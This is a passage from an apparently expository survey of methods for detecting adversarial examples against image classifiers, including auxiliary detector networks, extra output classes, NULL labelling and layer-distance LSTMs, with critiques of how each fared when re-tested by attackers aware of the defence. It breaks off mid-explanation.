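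On CIFAR-10, the DeepFool detectors were attached to the last layers and the others to a middle layer, whereas on ImageNet they were all attached to the same layer. If the last layers mostly reveal near-ties, a detector there would be of little use against other attacks. This difference in placement is only one possible explanation, because the target networks and images also differed between the two experiments.

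### Why there is anything to detect

Metzen and colleagues base their explanation on a geometric account by Tanay and Griffin. Natural images fill only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel values. If a class boundary runs close to this region and almost parallel to it, a short step towards the boundary takes an image across it and slightly out of the region, although the image still looks the same to a person. A detector could learn to recognize images that have left the region in the direction of a nearby boundary.

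A small network can learn to detect adversarial images only if attacks perturb them in consistent directions. Other researchers had already found universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network when added to almost any image. Their existence suggests some regularity. But there are many different universal perturbations with little in common, so an attack that computes a new perturbation for each image might still produce directions with no pattern. The detectors' success shows that the attacks in these experiments produced directions regular enough to learn.

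Metzen and colleagues say that a detector's ability to generalize depends mainly on how consistently attacks choose among the possible perturbations. They do not show that every attack has to be consistent, and they point out that an attacker could add randomness to make perturbations less regular, which they name as future work. If they are right about generalization, detection depends on patterns in the attack that an attacker can change, not on a property that all adversarial examples share.

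### Training against an attacker who knows the detector

Unlike Gong and colleagues, Metzen and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who knows about it. A weight σ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between fooling the target network and fooling the detector. The attacker ignores the detector at σ = 0 and the target network at σ = 1.

Metzen and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 1 and eleven values of σ. They counted only images that the target network misclassified, because an attacker who tries only to fool the detector can succeed by leaving a clean image unchanged.

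At a σ of 0.3 or 0.4, the accuracy of the detector from the earlier experiments was close to chance, while the target network's accuracy was below 30%. The detector had been trained on a fixed set of adversarial images, none of which were designed to evade it.

Their remedy is dynamic adversary training, which adapts adversarial training to detectors. Instead of preparing the attacked copies in advance, the defender makes new ones for each batch of training images:

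1. Select each image in the batch for attack with a probability of 0.5.
2. Draw the attacker's weight σ at random between 0 and 1.
3. Attack the selected images, taking account of the detector as it stands at that moment.
4. Update the detector on the resulting mixture of clean and attacked images.

The detector changes with every update, so the same photograph gets a different perturbation each time. Randomizing σ exposes the detector both to attackers who mostly ignore it and to those who concentrate on it.

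The training data is no longer fixed, because the attacker and detector keep adapting to each other. Training could in principle cycle, with the detector losing its ability to detect old attacks as it learns new ones. Metzen and colleagues report that in practice training converged stably without careful tuning.

The dynamically trained detector was more than 70% accurate at every value of σ. This is better than chance, but the test covered only the smallest perturbation size and the kind of attack used to train the detector.

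Metzen and colleagues offer two possible reasons why this detector is harder to fool. Fewer images may fool both networks, or such images may still exist but in irregular places that are hard to find with gradient-based attacks. The first explanation would mean the defence is stronger, but under the second, an attacker with a better search method could still succeed. An accuracy of 70% against one attack is consistent with either explanation.

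### What the re-test found

In their re-test, Carlini and Wagner attached this detector to the output of the ResNet's first residual block. It detected FGSM and JSMA adversarial examples with 99% probability, which confirmed that it worked on simple attacks.

Metzen and colleagues found the detector very difficult to train against their own stronger attack. They tried different optimizers, settings and starting weights, and the best version flagged 81% of images from an attacker unaware of the detector, at a false positive rate of 28%. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 3,500 would be real.

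That is a balanced accuracy of about 77%, still better than the 65% Gong's detector reached on CIFAR-10. Using intermediate features instead of pixels may have helped, although the two detectors also differ in other ways.

An attacker aware of the detector defeated it completely. The mean L2 distance needed for an adversarial example rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, compared with less than 5% for Gong's detector. But the starting distance was so small that even 0.227, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by only about one step out of 255. Carlini and Wagner could not distinguish these images from the originals by eye.

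Keeping the detector's parameters secret did not help much either. Images that fooled a stand-in detector also fooled the real one 84% of the time. This rose to 98% when the perturbations were 28% larger. Carlini and Wagner give these figures for MNIST, which is odd because they introduce the detector as a defence for CIFAR-10 only.

Carlini and Wagner's re-test did not cover the dynamically trained version. They say they trained the detector in the same way as Gong's, on a prepared set of attacked copies, and do not mention dynamic training. Their aware attacker therefore defeated a detector that Metzen and colleagues had already shown to perform near chance against this type of attacker.

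The 70% figure for dynamic training still stands, but only because nobody tested it in that study. The static detector's accuracy on simple attacks also looked excellent until someone tried a stronger attack. This evidence doesn't justify counting the dynamic detector as broken, still less as robust.

### A network that reads the dense layers

Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *DLA*, also used a secondary network but had it read a different part of the target network, the dense layers. Each unit in a dense layer takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Image classifiers usually have these layers near the end.

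The idea came from software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program their tests have exercised. Researchers had developed a similar measure for neural networks, called neuron coverage, based on which units become active. Sperl and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples activate the dense layers in an unusual pattern, regardless of which attack produced them.

They first attack the target network, spreading the wrong labels evenly over the other classes, and recommend keeping only the attacks that succeed. They then feed clean and attacked inputs through the target network and join the values of all its dense layers into one long list per input. The detector learns to classify these lists as clean or adversarial. It has five hidden layers of 112, 100, 300, 200 and 77 units and two outputs, and they train it for ten epochs with Adam. They use this design for all their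 image classifiers and admit that it sometimes underfits, failing to learn even its training data well.

They mostly report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with the true positive rate. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, it works out to

F1 = 2 · TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR)

A perfect detector scores 1. A detector that flags every input has both rates equal to 1 and scores 2/3, so the baseline is about 0.67 rather than 0.5.

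Detectors tested on the attack they were trained on scored between 0.975 and 0.993 on MNIST and between 0.727 and 0.855 on CIFAR-10, where the average false positive rate was 22%. The Carlini-Wagner attack was the hardest to detect. The detectors caught 72% of these attacks with a false positive rate of 24% on one target network, and 78% with a false positive rate of 37% on another. These results are slightly worse than those Carlini and Wagner measured for the middle-layer detector, which caught 81% with a false positive rate of 28%, although the target networks were different.

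In cross-tests by Sperl and colleagues, detectors trained on FGSM, DeepFool or the iterative attacks transferred well among those attacks. But on CIFAR-10 they were only 56 to 59% accurate on the Carlini-Wagner attack, and Sperl and colleagues note that, on one of the target networks, only a detector trained on that attack could detect it. These results give reason to doubt their claim that the method will most likely detect future, unknown attacks.

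They also trained a combined detector on all the attacks at once, and report an F1 score of 0.932 for it on one CIFAR-10 network. That score is inflated because the test set had several attacked images for every clean one. With five to one, which fits the reported accuracies, flagging every image would already score 0.91. On balanced tests against FGSM alone, the same detector had an accuracy of 0.708 and an F1 score of 0.771, which together imply that it flagged about 98% of attacked images and about 57% of clean ones.

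Two other experiments are more informative about what the detector had learned. In one, Sperl and colleagues added random noise to clean images, distorting them as much as an attack would. On MNIST, the F1 score for FGSM fell from 0.988 to 0.896, so the detector was not simply reacting to noise. In the other, they tried to train a detector to recognize clean images that the target network had misclassified. This failed, which suggests that an attack affects the dense layers in a way that an ordinary mistake does not.

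The method also worked on text and speech. It reached an F1 score of 0.960 on film reviews with some words replaced by similar ones, and 0.820 on recorded speech. Because recordings vary in length, the speech detector was built around an LSTM, a type of network for sequences.

Sperl and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector, using the objective and code that Carlini and Wagner had published for attacking other detectors. On MNIST, the attacker succeeded 99% of the time, but the mean L2 distance was 62% larger than without the detector. Gong's detector had increased it by about 13%.

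On CIFAR-10, the attacker succeeded 84.1% of the time, and the mean distance rose from 0.14 to 5.06. Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 5.06 changes each color value by about 23 steps out of 255, which a person could well notice. If this result held up, it would be by far the best of any detector so far.

However, the attacker could search for only 500 steps per batch of images on CIFAR-10, compared with 60,000 on MNIST. The same short search had fooled the undefended network with tiny changes, so the detector clearly made the attack harder. But a search that stops early tends to return larger perturbations and fail more often than a long one, and the MNIST result shows what happened when the attacker had more steps.

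### Auxiliary networks trained only on clean images

All the detectors so far need attacked images for training, and most of their failures come from attacks missing from the training set. In *Pulling Back the Curtain*, Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025) avoid this with U-CAN (unsupervised detection with contrastive auxiliary networks), which is trained only on clean images.

Like Metzen's detector, U-CAN adds small networks to a frozen target network, but it adds them at many layers: 16 for ResNet-50, 13 for VGG-16 and 12 for a vision transformer. Each added network reduces its layer's feature maps to a short vector and scales it to length 1, so each image becomes a point on a sphere.

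The auxiliary networks learn to group these points by class. Each class has a learned centre on the sphere, and θⱼ is the angle between an image's point and the centre of class j. For an image of class y, the loss at each layer, known as ArcFace, is

L = −log [ exp(s · cos(θ_y + m)) / (exp(s · cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ exp(s · cos θⱼ)) ]

where the sum runs over the other classes, s is a scale factor and m is a margin. Without m, this would be an ordinary softmax loss on the cosines. The margin makes the correct centre seem further away than it is. With a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, an image 30 degrees from its centre gets a cosine of 0.52 instead of 0.87. To reduce the loss, the network has to pull images of the same class closer together than a correct classification alone would require. ArcFace comes from face recognition, where a system has to tell apart very many similar faces.

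A small perturbation barely shows among the original features, but the hope is that it moves an image visibly away from these tight clusters. Mizrahi and colleagues keep the layers from a chosen depth onwards, guided by how well they separate the classes, and pass the new features to an existing detector, since U-CAN does not make that judgement itself. They tried two detectors, deep k-nearest neighbours (DKNN) and deep neural rejection (DNR). DKNN compares an input with stored clean images at each layer. DNR uses support vector machines, an older type of classifier, to reject inputs whose features do not fit any class.

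They tested all nine combinations of three target networks and three datasets: CIFAR-10, a set of 45 mammal species, and six classes from ImageNet. The table gives average F1 scores in percent at an ε of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several strong attacks. Feature squeezing compares the target network's predictions before and after simplifying the image.

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
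|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 84.4 | 90.9 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| DKNN | 72.8 | 86.4 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| DNR | 68.9 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| U-CAN with DKNN | 76.9 | 91.7 | 86.6 | 83.6 |
| U-CAN with DNR | 79.7 | 95.1 | 88.3 | 85.8 |

U-CAN improved both detectors on all four attacks, and feature squeezing beat U-CAN only on FGSM. These are good results for networks trained without adversarial examples, but there are several reasons for caution.

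Mizrahi and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score for each combination of attack, network and dataset. Finding that threshold requires attacked images with known labels, so the reported scores depend on adversarial examples even though the auxiliary networks don't need them. A defender facing an unknown attack would have to set the threshold without such examples.

The results also vary widely around the averages, and much of the average gain comes from cases in which DNR alone failed completely. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, DNR alone scored 98.9% on the Carlini-Wagner attack, and U-CAN lowered this to 93.7%. With the vision transformer, DNR alone scored 66.4%, about what a detector gets by flagging everything, and U-CAN raised this to 95.9%.

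The comparison with feature squeezing is also less clear than it looks. Two of feature squeezing's nine scores on the Carlini-Wagner attack were 47.1% and 13.2%, far below the 66.7% a detector would get by flagging every input. Replacing both with 66.7% would raise its average from 70.5% to 78.6%. U-CAN would still be ahead, but by about half as much.

The most serious gap is that Mizrahi and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about the detector. All their attacks target only the original classifier. Because the detector is trained on clean data, it doesn't depend on a list of known attacks, but this doesn't protect against someone who searches for an image that is misclassified and also falls inside the wrong class's cluster. The auxiliary networks are ordinary neural networks with gradients of their own, so there is no obvious reason they should be harder to fool than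 the networks Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017.

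## An extra output class for adversarial inputs: Grosse and Hosseini

The detectors in the last two sections are separate networks, even when they take another network's features as input. Grosse and colleagues instead added an extra output class for adversarial inputs to the classifier itself, so the classifier and the detector share all their weights. They started from a statistical argument that adversarial examples follow a different distribution from clean data, and first looked for the difference with an ordinary statistical test.

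### The argument from distributions

Grosse and colleagues distinguish three distributions for each class. The real distribution covers everything that belongs to the class, such as all the ways people write a 7. The learned distribution is the approximation that a classifier forms from limited training examples. The adversarial distribution covers the attacked copies. An attacked 7 is still a 7, so the adversarial distribution is compatible with the real one. But they argue that it must differ from the learned one, because otherwise the classifier would label the attacked copies correctly.

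If this is right, every attack has to leave the region that the training data cover, which gives a detector a signal that no attacker can remove. That would be a much firmer basis for detection than the one Metzen and colleagues offered, which was that the attacks of the time happened to use regular directions.

However, the argument proves less than that. The MNIST network in the paper mislabels about 8 in 1,000 clean test digits, which come from the same source as the training data, so a wrong label does not show that an input comes from elsewhere. A set of images that the network almost always mislabels is certainly unusual, but the difference may be a faint relation between hundreds of pixels that no practical test would detect. Grosse and colleagues hypothesize that a limited number of examples is enough to reveal the difference, but they could check this only for the attacks known at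 the time.

### A test for batches

The test compares a batch of clean inputs with a batch of suspect ones. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which takes a family F of functions, averages each function f over both batches, and finds the largest gap between the two averages:

MMD = max over f in F of [ (1/n) · Σᵢ f(xᵢ) − (1/m) · Σⱼ f(yⱼ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the clean inputs and y₁ to y_m the suspect ones. If both batches come from the same distribution, every function should have about the same average on each. To find out how large a gap chance alone produces, Grosse and colleagues resampled the data 10,000 times. They raised an alarm if a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. About one clean batch in 20 therefore sets off a false alarm, which is roughly the rate they measured.

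On MNIST, the test detected FGSM at an ε of 0.275 in all 200 repetitions with only 50 adversarial examples. Detecting JSMA, which changed about 20 pixels per image, took 100 examples. An attack on decision trees changed one pixel on average, and the test could not reliably detect it even with 500 examples. Sorting the images by class before testing reduced the number needed for JSMA to 50, but the paper's text and table differ on whether to sort by the true class or by the class the network assigned. This matters because a defender knows only the assigned class.

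The test can also react more strongly to a harmless change, such as blurring, than to an attack. Grosse and colleagues measured an MMD of 0.105 for clean test digits, 0.14 for JSMA examples, 0.603 for FGSM examples at an ε of 0.275, and 1.021 for digits they had blurred.

The test is hard to use as a detector mainly because it works on batches, and a single input reveals almost nothing about the distribution it came from. After an alarm on a batch of 100, an operator doesn't know which inputs to reject. An attacker can also hide a few adversarial examples among many clean inputs, and the test became less reliable as the share of clean inputs rose. Grosse and colleagues tried running it on single inputs, along with other simple outlier tests, but many of these did not work on such high-dimensional data.

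Carlini and Wagner re-evaluated the batch test on 100 MNIST images from their own, stronger attack, which they had not adapted to evade it. The test found no significant difference between these images and clean digits. On CIFAR-10 it failed even with all 10,000 test images. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without substantial modification.

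Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) supplied the modification in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*. They replaced the simple family of functions with one based on a neural network, tuned it to make the test as sensitive as possible, and changed the resampling to account for adversarial examples that are not independent of each other. They report that the improved test distinguishes the two kinds of data, so Grosse and colleagues may well have been right that the distributions differ. But a test that compares two sets of data still cannot flag individual inputs, as the extra class was meant to do.

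### Retraining with class N + 1

As with a binary detector, the procedure starts by training a network on clean data and making attacked copies of that data. Grosse and colleagues then train a new network with N + 1 outputs on both sets. Clean inputs keep their labels, and every attacked copy gets the label N + 1, whichever attack produced it.

Each training batch is two-thirds clean and one-third adversarial, whereas Gong's binary detector was trained on equal numbers of each. The extra class is still by far the largest. On MNIST, it makes up a third of each batch, while each of the ten digits averages about 7%.

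Grosse and colleagues trained the new network only once after the attack, so its training data included no attacks on the new network itself. They nevertheless tested it on such attacks, which is a harder test than the unaware attacker used in most early papers. They also made JSMA target the most likely of the original classes, so that it would not just push images into the extra class.

An attacked input can have three outcomes:

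- *Recovered*: the network still assigns the correct class, so the attack has done no harm.
- *Detected*: the network assigns class N + 1.
- *Missed*: the network assigns a wrong class among the original N. Grosse and colleagues call this the error.

An adversarial input helps the attacker only if the classifier neither flags it nor labels it correctly. When a binary detector fails to flag a harmless perturbation, its detection rate falls, but with an extra output class the same input can count as recovered if it receives the correct label.

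### Results on handwritten digits

Grosse and colleagues trained one MNIST network on FGSM adversarial examples with an ε of 0.275 and another on JSMA examples with up to 200 altered pixels. They then attacked each network with the method it had been trained on.

| Attack | Recovered | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 0.2% | 99.78% | 0.02% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.28 | 0.01% | 99.91% | 0.08% |
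| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 0% | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| JSMA, up to 80 pixels | 0.02% | 83.76% | 16.22% |

The almost perfect FGSM results come from a test that was easy in two ways. An ε of 0.2 is a fifth of the range from black to white, which is a clearly visible change. FGSM also only pushes an image away from its correct class, so nothing in the attack steers the image away from class N + 1. JSMA had to move each image into one of the original classes, and about one in six of its images succeeded.

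Adding the class reduced accuracy on clean digits from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, which means up to two and a half times as many errors. The network put about 0.5% of clean digits in the extra class. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 50 or 60 would be for a real attack, even at the detection rates in the table.

Some of these false alarms may be useful. The network trained on JSMA put many clean digits in the extra class that it would otherwise have given a wrong digit label, which is usually better than a confident mistake. Grosse and colleagues suggest having an expert look at such inputs. The network trained on FGSM did not show this pattern, and they take the difference as a sign that JSMA examples lie between the clean classes while FGSM examples lie elsewhere.

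### Other attacks and substitute networks

Grosse and colleagues tested each network on the attack used to train the other. The network trained on JSMA detected 77% of FGSM examples at an ε of 0.1, about 97% at 0.275 and over 99% at 0.6. But the network trained on FGSM detected only 9.6% of JSMA examples.

Metzen's ImageNet results showed a similar pattern, with better transfer from stronger attacks to weaker ones, but Gong's detector trained on JSMA did poorly on FGSM. The results may differ because Grosse and colleagues let JSMA alter up to 200 of a digit's 784 pixels during training, which covers a far wider range of changes than the 20 or so it needs to fool an ordinary network. Their FGSM images could also end up in the extra class, while Gong's could not because his detector was a separate network.

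Grosse and colleagues use "adaptive" for an attacker who switches between known attack methods. The term later came to mean an attacker who knows about the defense, who is much harder to withstand.

They also tested attacks made on a substitute network trained on the same data, which were less successful than direct attacks. With JSMA on MNIST, the defended network missed 16.2% of the examples from direct attacks, 6.7% of those made on a substitute with an extra class and 2.7% of those made on a substitute without one. When perturbations are small, the network can also recover the correct class for many examples. Of the FGSM examples made at an ε of 0.1 on a substitute without the extra class, it classified 42.7% correctly, detected 55.7% and missed 1.6%.

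### Malware and medical data

The extra class did much worse on DREBIN, a set of about 129,000 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. Each feature is 0 or 1, depending on whether the app has a certain property. Before retraining, JSMA could make the model misclassify nearly every app by changing an average of 2.3 of the 955 features. After retraining, JSMA still succeeded but needed an average of 5.8 changes.

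This is the source of the abstract's claim that the method either detects adversarial examples or forces the attacker to change over 150% more features. The percentage is correct, but it amounts to three or four more features out of 955. However, the experiment let the attacker change any feature, whereas a real malware author has to keep the program working, so each additional change might be harder in practice.

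To test whether the problem lay in the data or the attack, Grosse and colleagues tried a less efficient version of JSMA that initially needed 6.6 changes. After they retrained the network on its examples, this version failed completely, even when allowed up to 90 changes. The extra class could therefore work on binary data if the attack was inefficient enough. They suggest that larger perturbations give the network more to learn from, which fits the better results on MNIST.

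Attacks through a substitute network worked far better when the attacker knew what kind of defence to expect and copied it. The malware classifier missed 0.8% of the examples made on a substitute without an extra class, but 35.8% of those made on a substitute with one, about 45 times the rate.

The third dataset holds 3,966 blood serum samples, 1,280 of them from people with breast cancer. Grosse and colleagues used five measurements of microRNA, a type of small molecule, from each sample. They compared logistic regression, which is in effect a network without hidden layers, with a neural network with one hidden layer of four units. They gave both models an extra class and attacked them with FGSM, scaling ε to how much each measurement varies.

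| ε | Logistic regression, detected | Logistic regression, missed | Neural network, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.7% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.4 | 64.6% | 5.9% | 10.4% |
| 0.6 | 64.9% | 32.3% | 4.5% |
| 0.8 | 26.3% | 69.2% | 2.0% |
| 1.0 | 6.7% | 87.2% | 0.7% |

The logistic regression performed worst at an ε of 1.0, the perturbation size it was trained on. The neural network missed almost no adversarial examples at that size, although it was trained at 0.8. Both models lost about two percentage points of accuracy on clean samples.

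Grosse and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited capacity of logistic regression. The relevant limit is probably that it divides the space with flat boundaries, so if it assigns two points to a class, it also assigns every point between them to that class. The attack moves cancer samples towards the controls and controls towards the cancer samples. With a medium ε, both groups land in the gap between the two classes, where one flat-sided region can hold them. With a large ε, they pass each other and end up on opposite sides of the clean samples, so a flat-sided region that holds both groups must also include clean samples. Even four hidden units can bend the boundaries enough to avoid this.

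### What the re-test found

Carlini and Wagner trained the extra class on examples from their own stronger attack. On MNIST, the network then detected 98.5% of new examples from an attacker unaware of the defense and classified about half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1 in 100 succeeded. On CIFAR-10, it did as poorly as Gong's detector.

An attacker who knew about the extra class could still evade it. Every attack on the retrained MNIST network succeeded, and the mean L2 distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, or about 10%. On CIFAR-10 it rose by less than 5%. An L2 distance of 2.26 spread evenly over an MNIST digit changes each pixel by about 0.081, whereas the smallest FGSM perturbation in the direct tests by Grosse and colleagues was 0.2 per pixel.

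Keeping the network secret did not make the defence effective either. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker one half of the training data and the defender the other, so the attacker had to rely on their own network. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, as often as it did without the defence. The mean distance between original and adversarial inputs was 5.3, compared with 5.1 without the defence. Both distances are more than twice those of the direct attack, so the attacker had to make larger changes when the target network was unknown, but the extra class barely increased them further.

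This contradicts the favourable results with substitute networks, probably because those came from FGSM and JSMA, much weaker attacks. The re-test also casts doubt on the claim that any adversarial example must stand out from the training data, since the retrained network failed to detect examples almost as close to the originals as before.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote to their abstract. They write that the approach is "vulnerable if optimization-based attacks are used", and add that such attacks take more computation. This is true, but the extra computation gives little protection when a single successful image can be enough to do harm. The abstract still gives the original claims.

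### NULL labelling: a graded extra class

*Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2017) adds an extra class called NULL. It trains the network to give NULL more probability the more an input has been altered.

Hosseini and colleagues consider classifiers that companies offer as online services, where an attacker has to rely on examples that transfer from a substitute network. They regard a transferred example as a noisy version of one made directly on the service's own network. Ordinary classifiers tend to give a slightly noisy image the same label as the original, so the transferred example usually fools the service too. To block the transfer, the researchers want the classifier to become less sure of any label as its input moves away from clean data.

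A simple rule that puts every altered input in the extra class would cause trouble, in their view, because clean test images also differ slightly from the training images. A network that learned to reject every small deviation would reject many of those as well. Their training therefore has three steps:

1. Train the network on clean data for one epoch, so that attacks on it resemble attacks on a finished network.
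2. Attack a separate set of validation images, changing one pixel at a time until the label changes. Record how many pixels each image needed. This gives the labelling function f described below, which stays fixed from then on.
3. Train for another 200 epochs on a mixture. For each image, the network sees the clean version or a newly attacked one, with a probability of 0.5 each. The attacked version gets a graded label that depends on f.

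The function f(ε) is the share of validation images that the attack in step 2 could get misclassified by altering at most a fraction ε of the pixels. It starts near 0, since changing one or two pixels rarely fools the network, and rises to 1 when ε is large enough for the attack to always succeed. In step 3, the number of altered pixels varies at random between one and the number at which f(ε) reaches 1.

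The probability that the label gives to NULL is p = f(ε). The rest goes to the original classes, with q as the share of the correct class:

- NULL: p
- the correct class: q · (1 − p)
- each of the other K − 1 classes: (1 − q) · (1 − p) / (K − 1)

K is the number of original classes. Setting q slightly below 1, a common technique called label smoothing, keeps a network from becoming overconfident. Hosseini and colleagues chose the value that gave the best validation accuracy, 0.9 for MNIST and 0.6 for their other dataset. Unlike the network of Grosse and colleagues, theirs trains on attacks against itself as it changes, much like Metzen's dynamically trained detector.

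### One label worked by hand

Suppose a training image shows a 7 and the attack has altered 20 of its 784 pixels, or 2.6%. If the attack in step 2 fooled the network on 600 of 1,000 validation images by altering 20 pixels or fewer, then p is 0.6. With q at 0.9, the 7 gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and each of the other nine digits gets 0.1 × 0.4 / 9, or about 0.0044.

| Output | Clean image | Attacked, hard label | Attacked, graded label |
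|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Each other digit | 0.011 | 0 | 0.0044 |
| NULL | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

Grosse and colleagues would use the hard label. The cross-entropy loss is the sum of −(label × log output) over all outputs. If a network gives NULL a probability of 0.99, the 7 a probability of 0.009 and the other digits the remaining 0.001 between them, its loss under the hard label is 0.01, which is nearly perfect. Under the graded label its loss is 2.07, compared with 0.89 for a network whose output matches that label. Training with the hard label therefore pushes the network towards certainty that the image is an attack, while the graded label penalises it for giving too little probability to the 7, which the image still resembles.

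With a lighter perturbation, the correct class can keep the largest share of the label. If f is 0.05, the label gives 0.855 to the 7 and 0.05 to NULL. The two shares are equal when q · (1 − p) = p, or p = q / (1 + q), which is about 0.47 for a q of 0.9. NULL labelling therefore trains the network to classify the image correctly when the perturbation is light enough to keep p below this value, as in adversarial training, and to reject the image when p is above it.

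### How well NULL labelling worked

Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, which they converted to 28×28 greyscale images. Accuracy on clean test images rose slightly on MNIST, from 99.35% to 99.46%, and fell slightly on GTSRB, from 97.77% to 97.37%. Hosseini and colleagues give no separate false positive rate, but a clean image labelled NULL counts as an error, so the rate cannot be above 0.54% on MNIST or 2.63% on GTSRB. By comparison, the extra class of Grosse and colleagues lowered accuracy on MNIST.

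Besides the usual black-box attacker, Hosseini et al. considered a "blind" one who could not query the classifier and had only a small set of labelled images, 150 for MNIST and 250 for traffic signs. Even the blind attacker did well against an undefended network. When the attacker altered 10% of the pixels in MNIST images, 66% of the adversarial examples transferred to the network and were classified as the wrong digit the attacker had chosen. Altering 20% of the pixels raised this to 78%.

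With NULL labelling, no adversarial example transferred on MNIST in any of the experiments. On the traffic signs, the transfer rate was near zero for attacks that changed few pixels and below 10% for those that changed every pixel slightly. The classifier usually gave the correct label for lightly perturbed images and NULL for heavily perturbed ones. The failures came from moderate perturbations, which sometimes made it predict the wrong sign.

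Querying the classifier helped the attacker little, because most queries with adversarial examples returned NULL and revealed almost nothing about the boundaries between the real classes. A hidden detection score lacks this advantage, although an attacker who receives NULL does learn that the attempt failed.

All these tests used attackers who could not see the network's weights. Hosseini and colleagues criticise Metzen's detector because an attacker can fool it together with the classifier, but they never tried this on their own network. Zero transfer on MNIST is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because their attackers used simple gradient methods and substitutes trained on very little labelled data. The attacker who defeated the hard-label version, also without seeing its weights, had half the training set and a stronger attack. Graded labels may be more robust, but these experiments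 cannot establish that because their attackers had much less data and weaker attacks.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, a 2018 survey, nevertheless called the method the most effective defence its authors knew of. The re-test of the closely related extra class had been published more than a year earlier.

### Later versions of the extra class

An extra class can be trained without adversarial examples. Grosse and colleagues had noted that a defender could in theory train it on everything in the input space except the regions of the real classes, which would remove any assumption about the attacker, but they considered this infeasible. *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces* (2020) describes a feasible approximation for handwritten digits, in which the extra, or null, class is trained on images that mix several digits and on digits with shuffled pixels.

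An image with pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel, and a clean black-and-white digit lies near a corner. Most mixed digits lie between corners, so training on them confines each real class to the area around its corners. The mixed digits worked best against small perturbations, and the shuffled ones against large perturbations. Training on these images avoids the other detectors' dependence on known attacks, but the method suits digits unusually well, because natural photographs contain many intermediate values and so don't lie near the corners.

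The most developed recent version is DUCAT, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*. It adds a "dummy" class for every original class, so a network for ten classes has twenty outputs. If the network assigns an image to the dummy class for cats, the system flags it as a possible attack and labels it "cat". DUCAT can therefore flag an image and still recover its class, whereas a single extra class N + 1 could only flag it.

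DUCAT also uses graded labels. A clean image of a cat gets most of its label on "cat" and the rest on the paired dummy class, while an attacked image gets most of its label on the dummy class. When Wang and colleagues tried hard labels instead, the network did very well against the attack used in training but very badly against AutoAttack. This is the best evidence so far that hard labels make a network more likely to memorise one attack, which was the weakness of the extra class in 2017. However, it comes from a single, deliberately simple experiment.

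On CIFAR-10, adding dummy classes to a standard form of adversarial training raised accuracy on clean images from 82.9% to 88.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 58.6%. The gain under AutoAttack is large, since Wang and colleagues put normal progress in the field at about one percentage point a year.

The second gain disappeared when Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, re-tested the same defence with an attack that takes the dummy classes into account. Accuracy at an ε of 8/255 fell from 58.6% to 29.5%. Ordinary adversarial training had kept 46.7% under AutoAttack, well above 29.5%, although these two figures come from different attacks. AutoAttack had pushed images away from their correct class without regard to where they went, and many ended up in the paired dummy class, which the system turned back into the right answer. The FGSM attack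 used in the 2017 test also ignored where images went. Because tests with known attacks keep missing such weaknesses, some researchers have turned to extra classes that come with a mathematical proof of robustness.

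## An LSTM over distances at each layer: Carrara and colleagues

Metzen's detector takes its input from a single layer of the target network. Carrara, Becarelli and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial examples detection in features distance spaces*, instead tracked each image's features through the whole network. An attacked photograph of a cat still looks like a cat, but by the last layer its features must resemble those of another class, because the network mislabels it. Carrara and colleagues expected the features of such an image to change from layer to layer differently from those of a clean image given the same label, and they trained a detector to recognize the difference.

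### From an image to a distance path

The target network was a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Its main part is a chain of 16 blocks. The detector works in four steps:

1. Run the image through the target network and collect the output of each block. Average each feature map into one number, so that every block yields a single vector.
2. Measure how far this vector is from a reference point for each of the 1,000 classes. Every block has its own set of reference points.
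3. Put the 16 lists of 1,000 distances in order, from the first block to the last. This sequence is the distance path.
4. Feed the distance path to an LSTM, which outputs a detection score.

In symbols, the list of distances at block t is

e_t = ( d(o_t, p_t,1), d(o_t, p_t,2), …, d(o_t, p_t,C) )

where o_t is the averaged output of block t, p_t,c is the reference point of class c at that block, d is the distance and C is the number of classes. In ResNet-50 the averaged outputs grow from 256 numbers in the early blocks to 2,048 in the last ones. The distances always come to 1,000 numbers, so one set of LSTM weights can process every block.

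Carrara and colleagues tried two kinds of reference point, both computed from the target network's training images. The centroid of a class is the average of its vectors. The medoid is the vector of the training image with the smallest total distance to the others in its class. For the three values 1, 2 and 9, the centroid is 4 and the medoid is 2. They also tried two measures of closeness, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. The defender computes the reference points once and stores them.

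### How an LSTM processes the path

An LSTM (long short-term memory network), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Here a step is a block of the target network. The memory after step t is a list of numbers c_t, and the LSTM's output at that step is a list h_t of the same length, 100 in this detector. In the form now standard, each step computes

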